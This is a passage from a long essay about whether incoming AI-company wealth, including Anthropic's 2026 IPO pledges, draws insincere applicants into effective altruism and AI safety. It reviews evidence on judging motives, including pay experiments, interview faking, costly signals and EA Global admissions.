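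He also pointed out that the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of FTX, had rejected over 95% of applicants in its recent open call. This is good evidence that the money was not easy to get. It is weak evidence about applicants' sincerity, because the fund might have rejected sincere amateurs and accepted insincere applicants with polished proposals.

The strongest reply in the comments came from someone whom a later commenter identified as Habryka, presumably Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought the biggest risk was that more money would attract people willing to deceive and encourage existing members to deceive one another. His concern went further than CitizenTen's because it included people who had joined for good reasons. MacAskill also worried that people might come to believe whatever would help them get funded, although he suspected that too much deference to respected members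 was a bigger problem.

Others were less worried. One commenter argued that few grantees would run off with the money, since they could do so only once, and that the usual failure would be someone who didn't care and did little. A funder with more money than it could spend would lose little from such a grant. Another answered that a bad grantee can do harm, for example by competing with a better project or bungling a political campaign. A third doubted that anyone after money would choose EA grants, given how sceptical EA funders were. Someone replied that most non-profit grants require low salaries, whereas EA was perhaps the best-known source of high pay for non-profit work that outsiders found hard to assess.

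CitizenTen had predicted that more opportunists would get through however good the interviews were, and a hypothetical example supports this. Suppose 900 sincere people and 100 opportunists apply for grants, and the funder accepts 30% of the sincere applicants and 10% of the opportunists. It makes 280 grants, ten of them (3.6%) to opportunists. News of the money then attracts 100 more sincere applicants and 400 more opportunists. With the same screening, the funder makes 350 grants, 50 of them (14%) to opportunists, so it has gained 30 sincere grantees and 40 opportunists. That may be worthwhile if the extra 40 only waste money, but not if two or three of them end up advising a government.

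FTX collapsed in November 2022, and much of the money disappeared before anyone had measured who was applying for it. As a result, nobody found out whether more money would have changed the mix of motives.

### The return of the worry in 2026

The worry came back in May 2026 with a larger estimate. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that AI wealth could soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors want to give (Ransohoff 2026). She started with three pools of money and called her method napkin arithmetic.

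| Pool | Her reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | an older estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, raised because the company had since gained value | about $60 billion |

The total is about $370 billion, and she assumed the donors would like to give away 10% of it each year, or about $37 billion. For the higher figure, she doubled the two companies' valuations and raised the rate to 15%, which gives $111 billion, and she rounded this to "closer to" $100 billion. Americans already give about $600 billion a year to charity, so even the lower figure would add 6%.

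She estimated what donors would like to spend if they found enough worth funding. She expected they might not, because the organisations they admire are far too small to absorb the money. Funders who want to spend quickly and can't find enough good projects will be tempted to accept worse ones, and would be unusually welcoming to a newcomer with a plausible plan.

Members of EA shared the essay widely. One of them asked on the Forum, in *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?*, whether it was wise to announce so publicly that many billions were coming, and quoted CitizenTen's warning at length. The post describes almost all the money as destined for use according to EA principles. That seems unlikely, since well over half of the $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not an EA organisation.

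A community builder replied that "vultures" was an insulting name for people who were rationally looking for funding. This person usually preferred people who were deeply engaged in EA, but thought that leaders who weren't could run many projects well. The community builder shared the alarm about EA's culture and advised investing heavily in grantmaking before the money arrived. The original poster partly agreed, and said that people who treated the work as just another job might turn out fine. The poster mainly feared scammers drawn by a "billboard" advertising billions.

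The advice about grantmakers looks sound. Even an extra $1 billion a year for AI safety would require each of the field's estimated 30 to 60 grantmakers to give out another $17 million to $33 million a year. They would have less time for each applicant when they had more reason to look closely.

In August 2026, the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global predicted in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that AI money would change less than people expected. It recalled similar excitement over the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts) and MacKenzie Scott's donations.

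### What has arrived so far

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, its founders' promise to give away 80% of their stakes was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the promise was worth roughly $38 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the founders can withdraw the promise and that the value of all the giving depends on the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 but were trading at $82.78 five days after the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

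The founders' promise is one of several. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimates of about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion for the employees' pledges and $53 billion for the company's matching shares. The total is $156 billion, on top of the founders' $112 billion.

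Very little of this has reached a charity yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The clearest effect so far is that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for such work.

It is also unclear how much will go to EA and AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that they were the likely recipients. But just over 60 current and former staff have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, and Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the employees take part in the matching scheme, so most of the money employees give will probably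 come from people with no formal tie to EA.

Nobody has yet published evidence of a rush of opportunists into either community. For now, the new donors are a more obvious target for opportunists than the communities are. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that anyone who could find a future billionaire's email address or phone number would be "knocking down their door". He has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks it may matter more to know the advisers who plan their giving. An opportunist who reached the same conclusion would have no need to join either community.

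### Jobs at AI companies

Salaries, shares and prestige also attract people to Anthropic and its rivals. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get a job at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The founder of one coaching company thought this made sense if it raised their salary by $200,000, which would cover the fee in about a week. In August Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies, including about 90 in sales and over 60 in AI research and engineering.

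A career-minded newcomer to AI safety can now learn the field's methods on a free course, get a mentor's reference on a fellowship, and apply to an AI company for a job that has nothing to do with safety. When few employers wanted these skills, the same person would probably have stayed in safety. Programmes such as ARENA try to screen out people who plan to leave, but an applicant who sincerely intends to work on safety may get a much better offer outside the field six months later.

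Richard Ngo opposed judging student groups by the jobs their members get because he feared that EA would become Anthropic's recruiting pipeline. He first cited Habryka as claiming that most of EA's talent already worked there, but corrected himself after another commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out that Habryka had meant only the part of EA that works on AI safety. Denkenberger added that Anthropic jobs were a tiny share of those 80,000 Hours recommends, and that the company was EA's financial centre only in expectation. Michael Dickens agreed that Anthropic was not yet EA's cultural centre, but thought it could become one if it supplied most of the money. He thought that would plausibly be quite bad, because he finds typical views at Anthropic far too reckless.

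The best figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. So Anthropic recruits at EA events and has closer ties to EA than its rivals do. The figure doesn't show how many community members Anthropic hires. CEA could use the data behind its own top tier to count how many people in it work at Anthropic and how many of those do safety work.

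Even an exact count would not settle whether the pipeline is bad. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes AI safer will see a member's job there as a success, at least if it is a safety job, but someone who shares Dickens's view will think EA has trained staff for a company that adds to the danger. Organisers who send students there should tell them about this disagreement before they apply.

Altruism doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes with owning shares, and it can add to it. For example, an Anthropic employee might promise $1 million of her shares to a malaria charity, with the company matching the gift at three to one. She might then find a safety problem and expect the share price to fall by 10% if she insists on a delay. Her own savings would give her one reason not to insist, and her generosity would give her another, because the charity would lose $400,000 that would have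 protected children from malaria.

The same money can influence people who never work for an AI company. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic executive who co-founded GiveWell, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. METR, which tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but Transformer found that several other safety organisations have published no policy on gifts from AI company staff. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, advises such donors. A sincere researcher at an organisation without a published policy could still hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a likely donor's employer.

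### What three field experiments found

Economists have run field experiments to test whether better rewards attract less altruistic applicants. The three best known all involved public service jobs in poorer countries, and their results differed.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment run while the Mexican government was hiring about 350 agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned each recruitment site to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. Applicants took tests of intelligence and personality and answered questions about their motivation for public service. The higher salary attracted people who were more able and scored no worse on motivation, and it made them more likely to accept a job. The researchers estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the number of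 people willing to work for the programme by about 2%.

Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) found the opposite. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters in more than 300 Ugandan villages where the job was new. Promoters' earnings would vary, and Deserranno randomly chose whether each village heard a low, middle or high figure from the expected range for the same job. Higher figures brought more applicants and filled more vacancies, but they also made people think the job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated were less likely to apply. Socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

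*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), by Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee, reports an experiment that varied the career prospects advertised to applicants, but not their pay. When Zambia recruited community health workers in 48 districts, posters in a randomly chosen half emphasised the chance of a career in the health service, and posters in the other half emphasised serving the community. The career posters attracted applicants who were less altruistic on average, but the difference was among the less able applicants, most of whom the selection panels turned down. The more able applicants were just as altruistic as those in the other districts. Once hired, the career group made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

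The three jobs differed in what applicants already knew about them. Someone considering an ordinary government post learns little about the job from the salary, whereas a Ugandan villager considering an unfamiliar role had to guess its purpose partly from the pay. It also mattered how selective recruiters could be. The Zambian panels had enough applicants to reject the weak ones, but some Ugandan vacancies went unfilled.

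The researchers also measured different things. The Mexican study ended with recruitment, so it can't show whether the better-paid agents did better work. Its applicants answered the questions about motivation while trying to get a job, so they may have made themselves sound better, although applicants at both salaries had the same reason to. The Ugandan and Zambian researchers followed people into the job. In Uganda, disappointment could explain part of the difference in how long people stayed, since some had heard a high figure for earnings and then earned an ordinary amount.

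The Mexican result is reassuring about salaries. An AI safety organisation that raises an accountant's pay by a third will probably get better accountants, and has little reason to fear that they will care less about the mission. The Ugandan result is more relevant to a first grant for a student, who may know about as much about AI safety as the villagers knew about health promotion. If the first thing she hears about a fellowship is that it pays $50,000 without conditions, she will reasonably conclude that it is mainly about the money. An idealistic friend will conclude the same and may decide not to apply. Funders could offer the same sum but describe the work first when they advertise.

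The Zambian result suggests that a funder with many applicants can offer attractive careers and remove the wrong people later. EA and AI safety programmes have many applicants. But selection worked in Zambia because the altruists and the able applicants were largely the same people, and the researchers could then count the health workers' visits and meetings. Nobody knows whether ability and altruism go together among applicants for AI safety grants, and a funder can't measure a year of thinking about deceptive AI in the same way.

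None of the experiments offered anything like a $200,000 raise, or followed people who had joined for modest pay and later received a far better offer elsewhere, which is the situation of a young safety researcher today. A programme as large as SPAR could run a small version of these experiments by putting the career benefits at the top of half its advertisements and the problem at the top of the other half, selecting applicants the same way, and checking two years later who was still working on safety.

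## By what signs can a newcomer's motives be judged?

The field experiments compared groups of applicants, but a gatekeeper has to judge one person at a time, often from a form and an hour's conversation. The applicant usually knows which answers will help. The evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake, is what people say about their reasons, how well they know the ideas, how they reason about a case where duty and self-interest conflict, what they have given up, and how they behave over a long period. The signs that are harder to fake take longer to observe and are easier to see in people the gatekeeper already knows, so few gatekeepers can rely on those alone.

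### Stated reasons

Nearly every application form includes a question about why the applicant wants the job. Anthropic has asked candidates on its form why they want to work there and told them it values the answer highly. A good answer shows that the applicant knows what the employer cares about and has made an effort. AI has made that effort harder to see. In 2026, senior people at AI safety organisations told interviewers that applications had become so easy to produce that many no longer showed real interest, and that written answers no longer reliably showed whether someone could think clearly.

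Meeting applicants in person helps less than one might hope. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) defines faking as consciously distorting one's answers to score better or make a better impression. Levashina and Campion asked American students anonymously what they had done in interviews, and over 90% admitted to faking in some way. In the largest group, of 589 students, 96% had to some extent pretended to agree with an interviewer. Fewer, between 28% and 75%, admitted to behaviour closer to lying, such as claiming someone else's achievements. These percentages seem to include anyone who had done these things even a little.

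Lying also seemed to help applicants. Levashina and Campion followed 85 students through real interviews. They estimated that a student at a first interview who neither invented nor hid anything had a 31% chance of a further interview or an offer, compared with 77% for one who invented things to a small extent. With so few students these figures are rough, and Levashina and Campion warn that allowing for other influences might change them. Flattering interviewers and pretending to agree with them made no measurable difference, but these employers presumably weren't judging applicants on their beliefs. An AI safety organisation that does judge applicants on their beliefs gives them a reason to pretend to agree.

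Nobody has found a good way to stop applicants from faking in interviews. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports three experiments in which none of the countermeasures reduced faking, and warning applicants against it partly backfired by annoying them. Earlier research it reviews suggests that interviewers can hardly detect faking.

A newcomer's stated reasons are most informative when they reflect badly on the newcomer. The student who admitted going to an early EA event partly to find a job made a worse impression by saying so, and someone faking their motives would have been less likely to mention it. But such admissions are useful evidence only if interviewers don't penalize them, because applicants soon learn what to leave out.

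### Command of the ideas

Someone who can explain why an AI model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards has at least spent time on the subject, but someone pretending to care about it can do the same. For example, an eight-week introductory fellowship at three hours a week takes 24 hours, so a student who completed one only to win a $50,000 scholarship would earn about $2,000 an hour.

Knowledge does predict how well people will do a job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues brought together the existing reviews of hiring methods in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They measured each method by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

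| Hiring method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | 0.42 |
| Test of knowledge needed for the job | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Integrity test (a questionnaire about honesty) | 0.31 |
| Choosing the best response to an imagined situation | 0.26 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Questionnaire on conscientiousness | 0.19 |
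| Relevant experience before hiring | 0.07 |

Measured by squared correlation, a structured interview accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance, and an unstructured chat for less than 4%. An organiser who assesses students over coffee is using something close to an unstructured chat.

Employers see later performance only for the people they hire, the same problem that weakened Yale EA's study of its scores. Older reviews raised their figures to allow for this, and Sackett and colleagues concluded that they had raised them too much. Other psychologists dispute this, and if they are right, the true figures are higher. The integrity figure is the least certain because it averages the results of two large reviews, 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has explained why they differ.

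All these studies measure how well people did their jobs, usually by their supervisors' ratings, but not why they did them. A pretender who knows the subject may be an excellent employee until his interests conflict with his employer's. He may also have learned which answers a gatekeeper expects, and CEA's conference staff say they try not to reward people for guessing them. An interviewer can make guessing harder by asking which of the field's arguments an applicant finds weakest and what would change her mind, since most courses spend more time on the case for a view than on its flaws. A clever pretender will prepare for that question too, but he will have to think about those flaws to do so.

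### Cases where duty and advantage part

An interviewer might ask: "You have a one-year grant to study how to detect deception in AI models. After four months you are fairly sure your idea won't work. What do you do?" The applicant would gain by saying nothing and collecting eight more months of pay. It is less obvious what she should do. She could return the money, ask to change topic, or spend another month making sure and then publish the failure so that nobody repeats it. The interviewer can listen for whether she thinks to tell the funder, and whether she notices that she has a motive for believing the idea might still work. A question with one obviously virtuous answer would reveal less, because everyone would give it.

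Applicants can still fake their answers in interviews. In an experiment by Levashina and Campion, 151 students took practice interviews as part of a careers course. Some answered hypothetical questions, such as how they would persuade colleagues who opposed a good idea, while others described a time when they had done so. The students reported how much they had faked on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5, and the average was 1.65 for hypothetical questions and 1.41 for questions about the past.

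Some interviewers also used follow-up prompts such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" Levashina and Campion expected these to reduce faking, but they increased it, to 1.98 for hypothetical questions and 1.83 for questions about the past. Students said afterwards that they had taken the prompts as hints about what mattered. So an interviewer who asks "And would you tell the funder?" gives away the answer.

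A good answer also shows only that the applicant knows what she ought to do. She may reason well about the grant and still say nothing if she is eight months from being unable to pay her mortgage. An insincere applicant with a philosophy degree will probably do better on such questions than a sincere engineer who has never had to put his principles into words.

### Past conduct at one's own cost

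Asking what someone has already given up avoids part of this problem. An applicant may have turned down a better-paid job, lost a publication by reporting a mistake, or spent two years of evenings visiting prisoners. In the experiment, questions about the past reduced exaggeration and flattery but made no clear difference to outright invention, so interviewers should prefer events that someone else can confirm.

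The economist Michael Spence explained in his 1973 paper "Job Market Signaling" why a costly act can be good evidence when words are not. In his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but it can see how much schooling they have. A year of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, half as much.

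Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on schooling to gain 1, so he doesn't study. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 to gain 1, so she does. Employers find that the educated workers are more productive, although in this model schooling teaches nothing useful. Any requirement between one and two years has the same effect. If employers ask for less than one year, everyone studies, and if they ask for more than two, nobody does.

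A costly signal of altruism depends on the same difference. Giving away £2,500 is a smaller sacrifice for a sincere person than for a pretender with the same income, because the sincere person wanted the money to go to that cause anyway.

The size of the reward matters as much as the size of the sacrifice. If employers in Spence's example paid educated workers 3 more rather than 1 more, the less productive worker would spend 1.5 on schooling, and employers would have to require between three and six years of it to tell the two kinds of worker apart again. A sacrifice that was good evidence when a job in EA paid £15,000 may therefore be poor evidence when a successful applicant can expect ten times as much.

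### Strict churches and communes

The economist Laurence Iannaccone used a similar argument in "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994) to explain why demanding churches often do better than relaxed ones. He argued that free riders enjoy a congregation's company, singing and help in hard times but contribute little. A church that restricts its members' dress, diet or friendships drives away people who are only half interested. Those who remain also have fewer things to do outside the church, so they put more into it. Each member then gets more from the others, and for some people this is worth the restrictions. He also thought a church could be too strict and lose people worth keeping.

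In 2003 the anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the theory on 83 American communes of the 19th century. They counted the demands each commune made, such as giving up certain foods or possessions, and checked how long it lasted. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more, but secular communes did not.

The religious result may partly reflect members so devoted that they would have accepted strict rules and stayed together anyway. The secular result is more relevant to EA, a secular movement whose members like to argue. People may accept a sacrifice they regard as sacred but resent one that a committee proposed and could withdraw. Strict demands would also put off people with good alternatives, whom AI safety particularly wants.

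### Pledges and frugality

CEA's very low pay in its early days was an unintended sign of people's motives, since few would have joined for the money. In the 2022 debate over funding, EA Forum members said that frugality had served as a hard-to-fake sign of altruism and discussed what could replace it. One suggested veganism and a record of cooperating with people who held other views.

A giving pledge is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody can enforce the Giving What We Can pledge, and a student who promises a tenth of her future income has given up nothing yet. Several years of donation receipts would be much better evidence, and the donations would do some good, unlike the schooling in Spence's model. Even so, the same donation is a smaller sacrifice for someone with more money. Suppose a fellowship is worth 10 units to every applicant, and its organisers take anyone who gave away £2,500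 last year.

| Applicant | What giving £2,500 costs them | Do they give it to get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, average income | 6 | Yes |
| Insincere, average income | 12 | No |
| Sincere, little money | 14 | No |
| Insincere, rich | 3 | Yes |

The main objection to using donations as a test of motives is that it works only for people on average incomes. It admits rich people with the wrong motives and rejects poor people with the right ones. Asking for a share of income rather than a fixed sum reduces the unfairness without removing it, because giving up a tenth of £20,000 may mean going without heating, while giving up a tenth of £200,000 means going without a holiday. Frugality is a flawed test for the same reason. A graduate whose parents would support him if he ran out of money can live cheaply for a few years as an adventure, while someone who sends money home can't afford to take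 a low-paid job.

Rich people can also use thrift to improve their reputations. Sam Bankman-Fried was well known for his vegan diet and his Toyota Corolla while his exchange was misusing its customers' money. Driving a modest car took almost no sacrifice from a man worth billions, so it was weak evidence of his motives.

A fairer gatekeeper would ask what people did with what they had. Someone with no savings may have looked after a sick neighbour for years or risked her job to report a safety fault, and may not think to mention it on a form that asks about donations and conferences. People who show this kind of altruism may also differ in temperament from typical EA members. When psychologists compared EA members with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, the EA members tended to stand out for reasoning ability and the donors for empathy. Both qualities predicted altruism towards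 distant people. Interviewers who mainly test reasoning could easily turn away someone who has given a kidney to a stranger.

### Who went to Mississippi

The best evidence on which signs predict real sacrifice comes from the American civil rights movement. In 1964 the Freedom Summer project recruited volunteers, mostly northern students, to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of the project's workers that June. In a study published in 1986, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applicants who went with those who didn't. He used the original application files, which he found at the Martin Luther King Jr. Center in Atlanta, according to the French journal Contretemps.

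McAdam had files on 720 people who went and 241, about a quarter of the total, who dropped out. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. *Activism and social linkages* quotes a passage, apparently from McAdam's later book on the project, which says that the volunteers were hardly more committed to it than those who stayed at home, but that their ties put them in a better position to act on their commitment. Those who were still activists years later also had stronger links to organisations and to other activists.

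Commitment may still have mattered a great deal. Everyone in McAdam's files had volunteered to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi, so most uncommitted people were never part of his comparison. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. A programme whose applicants have already met one demanding requirement will probably learn little by asking them to express their commitment again, and more by asking what they have done before.

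Ties to other participants predict who will turn up, but turning up isn't the same as having good motives. A volunteer may have turned up because he couldn't face telling his roommate he was staying behind. A fellowship that wants people to finish could reasonably give weight to such ties. A funder worried about insincerity should be more careful, since someone who joined because of his friends may leave with them, and an insincere person can make friends too.

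### Conduct over a long acquaintance

The longer someone fakes their motives, the more likely they are to be found out. Suppose they have a 5% chance each month of giving themselves away, perhaps by taking credit for a colleague's work or losing interest in a task that nobody will notice. The chance that they slip at least once is about 10% over a two-month trial and about 71% over two years. Knowing someone for a long time also lets people learn things they can't learn from an interview, such as whether the person admits mistakes before others find them.

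Someone faking good motives behaves best in front of people who hand out jobs and grants, so those with little to offer him will see the most of what he is really like. One EA Forum member therefore suggested asking colleagues and subordinates for their views before promoting anyone. Another recalled that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, once tried to turn away founders who behaved badly, even if they seemed likely to succeed.

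But the 71% figure holds only if somebody is watching and will recognise a slip. Friends explain away bad behaviour, and the longer they have known someone, the more embarrassing it would be to have misjudged him. A person may also behave well for years because nothing has tempted him. A volunteer who has booked rooms for a student group since 2023 has shown that he is reliable and likes the group, but not what he would do if he controlled $5 million and a friend sent him a weak proposal.

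Long acquaintance is also the least fairly distributed kind of evidence. An engineer who applies from a town with no group has nobody in the field who has known him for two years. A gatekeeper who doesn't know an applicant well usually asks for a reference from someone who does, but references have their own problems.

### Could a questionnaire find altruists?

A group of psychologists has tried to measure what draws people to EA. They began with a long list of statements, dropped those that did not predict interest in EA, and kept two sets of six, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "Expansive altruism" means being willing to use one's own money and time to help others, even people who are far away and stir no emotional pull. "Effectiveness-focus" means choosing whatever does the most good, even when that is uncomfortable, for example by helping a large group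 rather than a small one when this seems unfair. The two are weakly related (a correlation of 0.23), so many people have one and lack the other.

| Group | People | Average of 5 or more on both scales | Average of 6 or more on both scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| American online workers | 534 | 14% | 3% |
| New York University undergraduates | 96 | 6% | 2% |
| EA members, recruited through social media | 226 | 81% | 33% |

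The scales also predicted behaviour to some extent. In tasks where people could keep money or donate it, those who scored higher on expansive altruism donated more (a correlation of 0.34).

A bar of 5 on both scales passes most EA members and few other people, but it may work less well as a screen for applicants, because the people in these studies had no reason to lie. An applicant who wants a place can easily see that he should strongly agree that people in rich countries ought to donate a substantial part of their income. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007) found in *Do applicants fake?* that real job applicants do distort their answers to personality questionnaires, and that this changes who ranks highest. They advise employers never to use such questionnaires alone.

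The bar would misjudge some people even if everyone answered honestly. About one in five of the EA members would fail it, and it would count against the nurse from an earlier section, who shares EA's principles but might not agree that people living thousands of years from now deserve much emphasis. A teaching assistant tried the scales on 27 Stanford first-years taking a course on preventing human extinction, and only one scored 5 or more on both. The teaching assistant, who scored 4.2 for expansive altruism, would have failed too. EA members may also have scored highly partly because they absorbed the movement's views after joining, and nobody tested them before they joined.

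The scales would be more useful where nobody gains by lying. For example, a programme that tried two versions of an advertisement could send both groups of applicants an anonymous questionnaire after admissions closed, to find out whether the version that stressed careers had attracted less altruistic people.

### What AI safety employers look for

Employers describe their tests of motives mostly in general terms. OpenAI's interview guide lists alignment with the company's mission and values among the qualities it wants, and Anthropic asks about motives on its application form.

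The senior people interviewed in 2026 had no shared standard for non-research jobs. For operations roles, most relied on a work test, which shows whether someone can plan an event or sort out a budget but not what their motives are. Employers used to treat completing an EA fellowship as a sign of shared values, but they now find it harder to interpret as AI safety separates from EA. The field also has not settled on new words for expressing commitment, so questions about values still favour people who already know the community.

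Some employers also wanted people who were comfortable with the field's habits, such as explaining their reasoning in great detail and ignoring convention. Someone can care deeply about AI risk and still dislike working this way, so an interviewer who treats that discomfort as a lack of commitment will misjudge them.

An easy way to separate commitment from familiarity would be to send every candidate the same ten pages a week before the interview and ask only about those. Outsiders could then show how they think about the problem, and insiders would gain less from having been to the right events, though the employer would still not know whether any of them were sincere.

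### What a fallible interview achieves

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are insincere. An interview flags 60% of the insincere applicants and 20% of the sincere ones. Both rates are invented, and the first is probably too high, because interviewers are bad at detecting faking. The interview flags 60 insincere people and 180 sincere ones. If the programme rejects everyone flagged, it turns away three sincere people for each insincere one, and the insincere share falls from 10% of applicants to about 5% of those admitted (40 of 760).

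The result depends heavily on how many pretenders apply, which nobody knows.

| Insincere people among 1,000 applicants | People flagged | Share of those flagged who are insincere | Share of those admitted who are insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 204 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 240 | 25% | 5% |
| 300 | 320 | 56% | 18% |

With ten pretenders, the programme would reject 33 sincere people for each pretender it caught. With 300, more than half of the people it rejected would be insincere, but so would nearly one in five of those it admitted. So the same interview can be far too harsh when few people have heard that money is available, and too weak a year later when many have.

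The programme could instead check flagged people more closely, by confirming what they say they have done or giving them a short trial. In the case with 100 pretenders, it would check 240 people. If the check catches 80% of the insincere people it examines and wrongly rejects 10% of the sincere ones, the programme turns away 48 pretenders and 18 sincere applicants. It admits 934 people, of whom 52, or 5.6%, are insincere. That is almost the same share as before, but the programme rejects 162 fewer sincere people. If each check took a senior person two hours, the checks would take 480 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work.

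## How selective should entry be?

Since every test of motive turns away some sincere people, strict selection is easiest to accept when places are scarce or one bad admission could do great harm. Neither is really true of EA Global, CEA's main conference. CEA can book a bigger venue, and an attendee who doesn't belong there mostly just wastes a little of other people's time. CEA still selects attendees, and it has publicly defended doing so and published its approval rates, which makes EA Global a good case for studying the benefits and drawbacks of selection.

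### The argument for opening EA Global

In *Open EA Global* (2022), Scott Alexander argued that anyone who wants to attend should be able to. About 1,500 people had gone to the latest EA Global, compared with 10,000 at the American Psychiatric Association's conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He concluded that CEA kept EA Global small by choice.

Alexander doubted that anyone can reliably spot promising people. He and the journalist Kelsey Piper had once advised a student group whose members were planning their internships years ahead. In his early twenties he taught English in Japan for $20,000 a year, and Piper was on leave from college, babysitting for room and board. Piper's example is weaker than it looks, because people who had been in Stanford's EA group with her replied that they had thought her obviously promising, even during her leave. Piper agreed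 that anyone could have judged her from her blog. So people who had read her work could recognise her ability, though a form asking about achievements might well have missed it.

He was also worried about people who never apply. He himself had stopped applying because he didn't want to take the place of a student who had dreamed of going for years. When he mentioned this to a group of five, two others said they had stopped for similar reasons. EA attracts people who ask whether someone else would make better use of a place, and he guessed that hundreds of them might be staying away.

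Selectors also favour the qualities they already recognise. At the 2017 conference, Alexander sat opposite a recovering alcoholic who wanted social events to stop serving alcohol by default and could cite studies of alcohol's harms. Alexander wasn't convinced this was a better cause than malaria nets, but he still thinks about that conversation more than any other from the weekend. Staff looking for gifted young mathematicians would probably have rejected the man, although the 2017 staff evidently let him in.

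Finally, rejection hurts applicants. Alexander quoted an anonymous comment circulating on Twitter from someone who had changed careers because of EA but couldn't get into its main conference. He suggested opening the conference to everyone and restricting only the networking app to the 1,500 most promising people, or running separate selective conferences for AI and global health.

### CEA's defence

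Eli Nathan, then the head of EA Global, replied that the conference exists to make the world better rather than to make EA members happy. Attendees consistently report that one-to-one conversations are the most valuable part. He thought newcomers would often do better to learn the basics first, just as he would want to know how machine learning works before going to a conference about it.

Nathan was particularly concerned about senior people, whom everyone wants to meet because they can offer jobs and mentoring. Some had complained to CEA that events were not selective enough, though few would say so publicly because it sounds elitist. He also wanted to keep out anyone who had caused problems at past events or seemed likely to.

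Alexander asked what harm the extra people would do if the app stayed selective. Nathan answered that attendees might spend less time on the most valuable conversations, many of which happen by chance, and that two levels of app access would cause more hurt feelings than they prevented. Alexander still couldn't see how a bigger crowd would hurt senior attendees. He pointed out that an expert on plant-based meat already shares the conference with epidemiologists and AI researchers and has to choose carefully whom to meet, so he doubted that twice as many people would make a good chance conversation much less likely.

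Some attendees supported Nathan from their own experience. One was more willing to meet strangers because CEA had selected them, and had skipped some years because a weekend of meetings was so exhausting. Oliver Habryka said he would probably stop attending if the conference were open to everyone, and that admissions were one of the few ways left to influence EA's culture. But another commenter was rejected, then got in after getting an internship at an EA organisation, and said the internship had hardly changed their character. If admissions staff are trying to select for culture, an application form gives them little useful evidence of it.

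Nathan did have a good answer to Alexander's scruples. CEA admitted everyone who met a fixed standard, so Alexander would not be taking anyone's place. But CEA had been telling applicants the opposite. It listed limited space on its website as the most common reason for rejection, and in its acceptance email it asked people who couldn't come to let it know, so that another applicant could have their place. CEA corrected the wording after commenters quoted it. CEA had therefore caused some of the reluctance Alexander described, and could reduce it without lowering the standard.

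### Constance Li's three rejections

The anonymous comment came from Constance Li (not the Li who reported CEA's growth figures), who told her story on the EA Forum under her own name in September 2022. She had joined EA in 2010, when Peter Singer spoke at her university. A campaign she ran at the university has since moved over $2 million of spending to cage-free eggs. She had planned to become a vet but trained as a doctor because EA then recommended earning to give.

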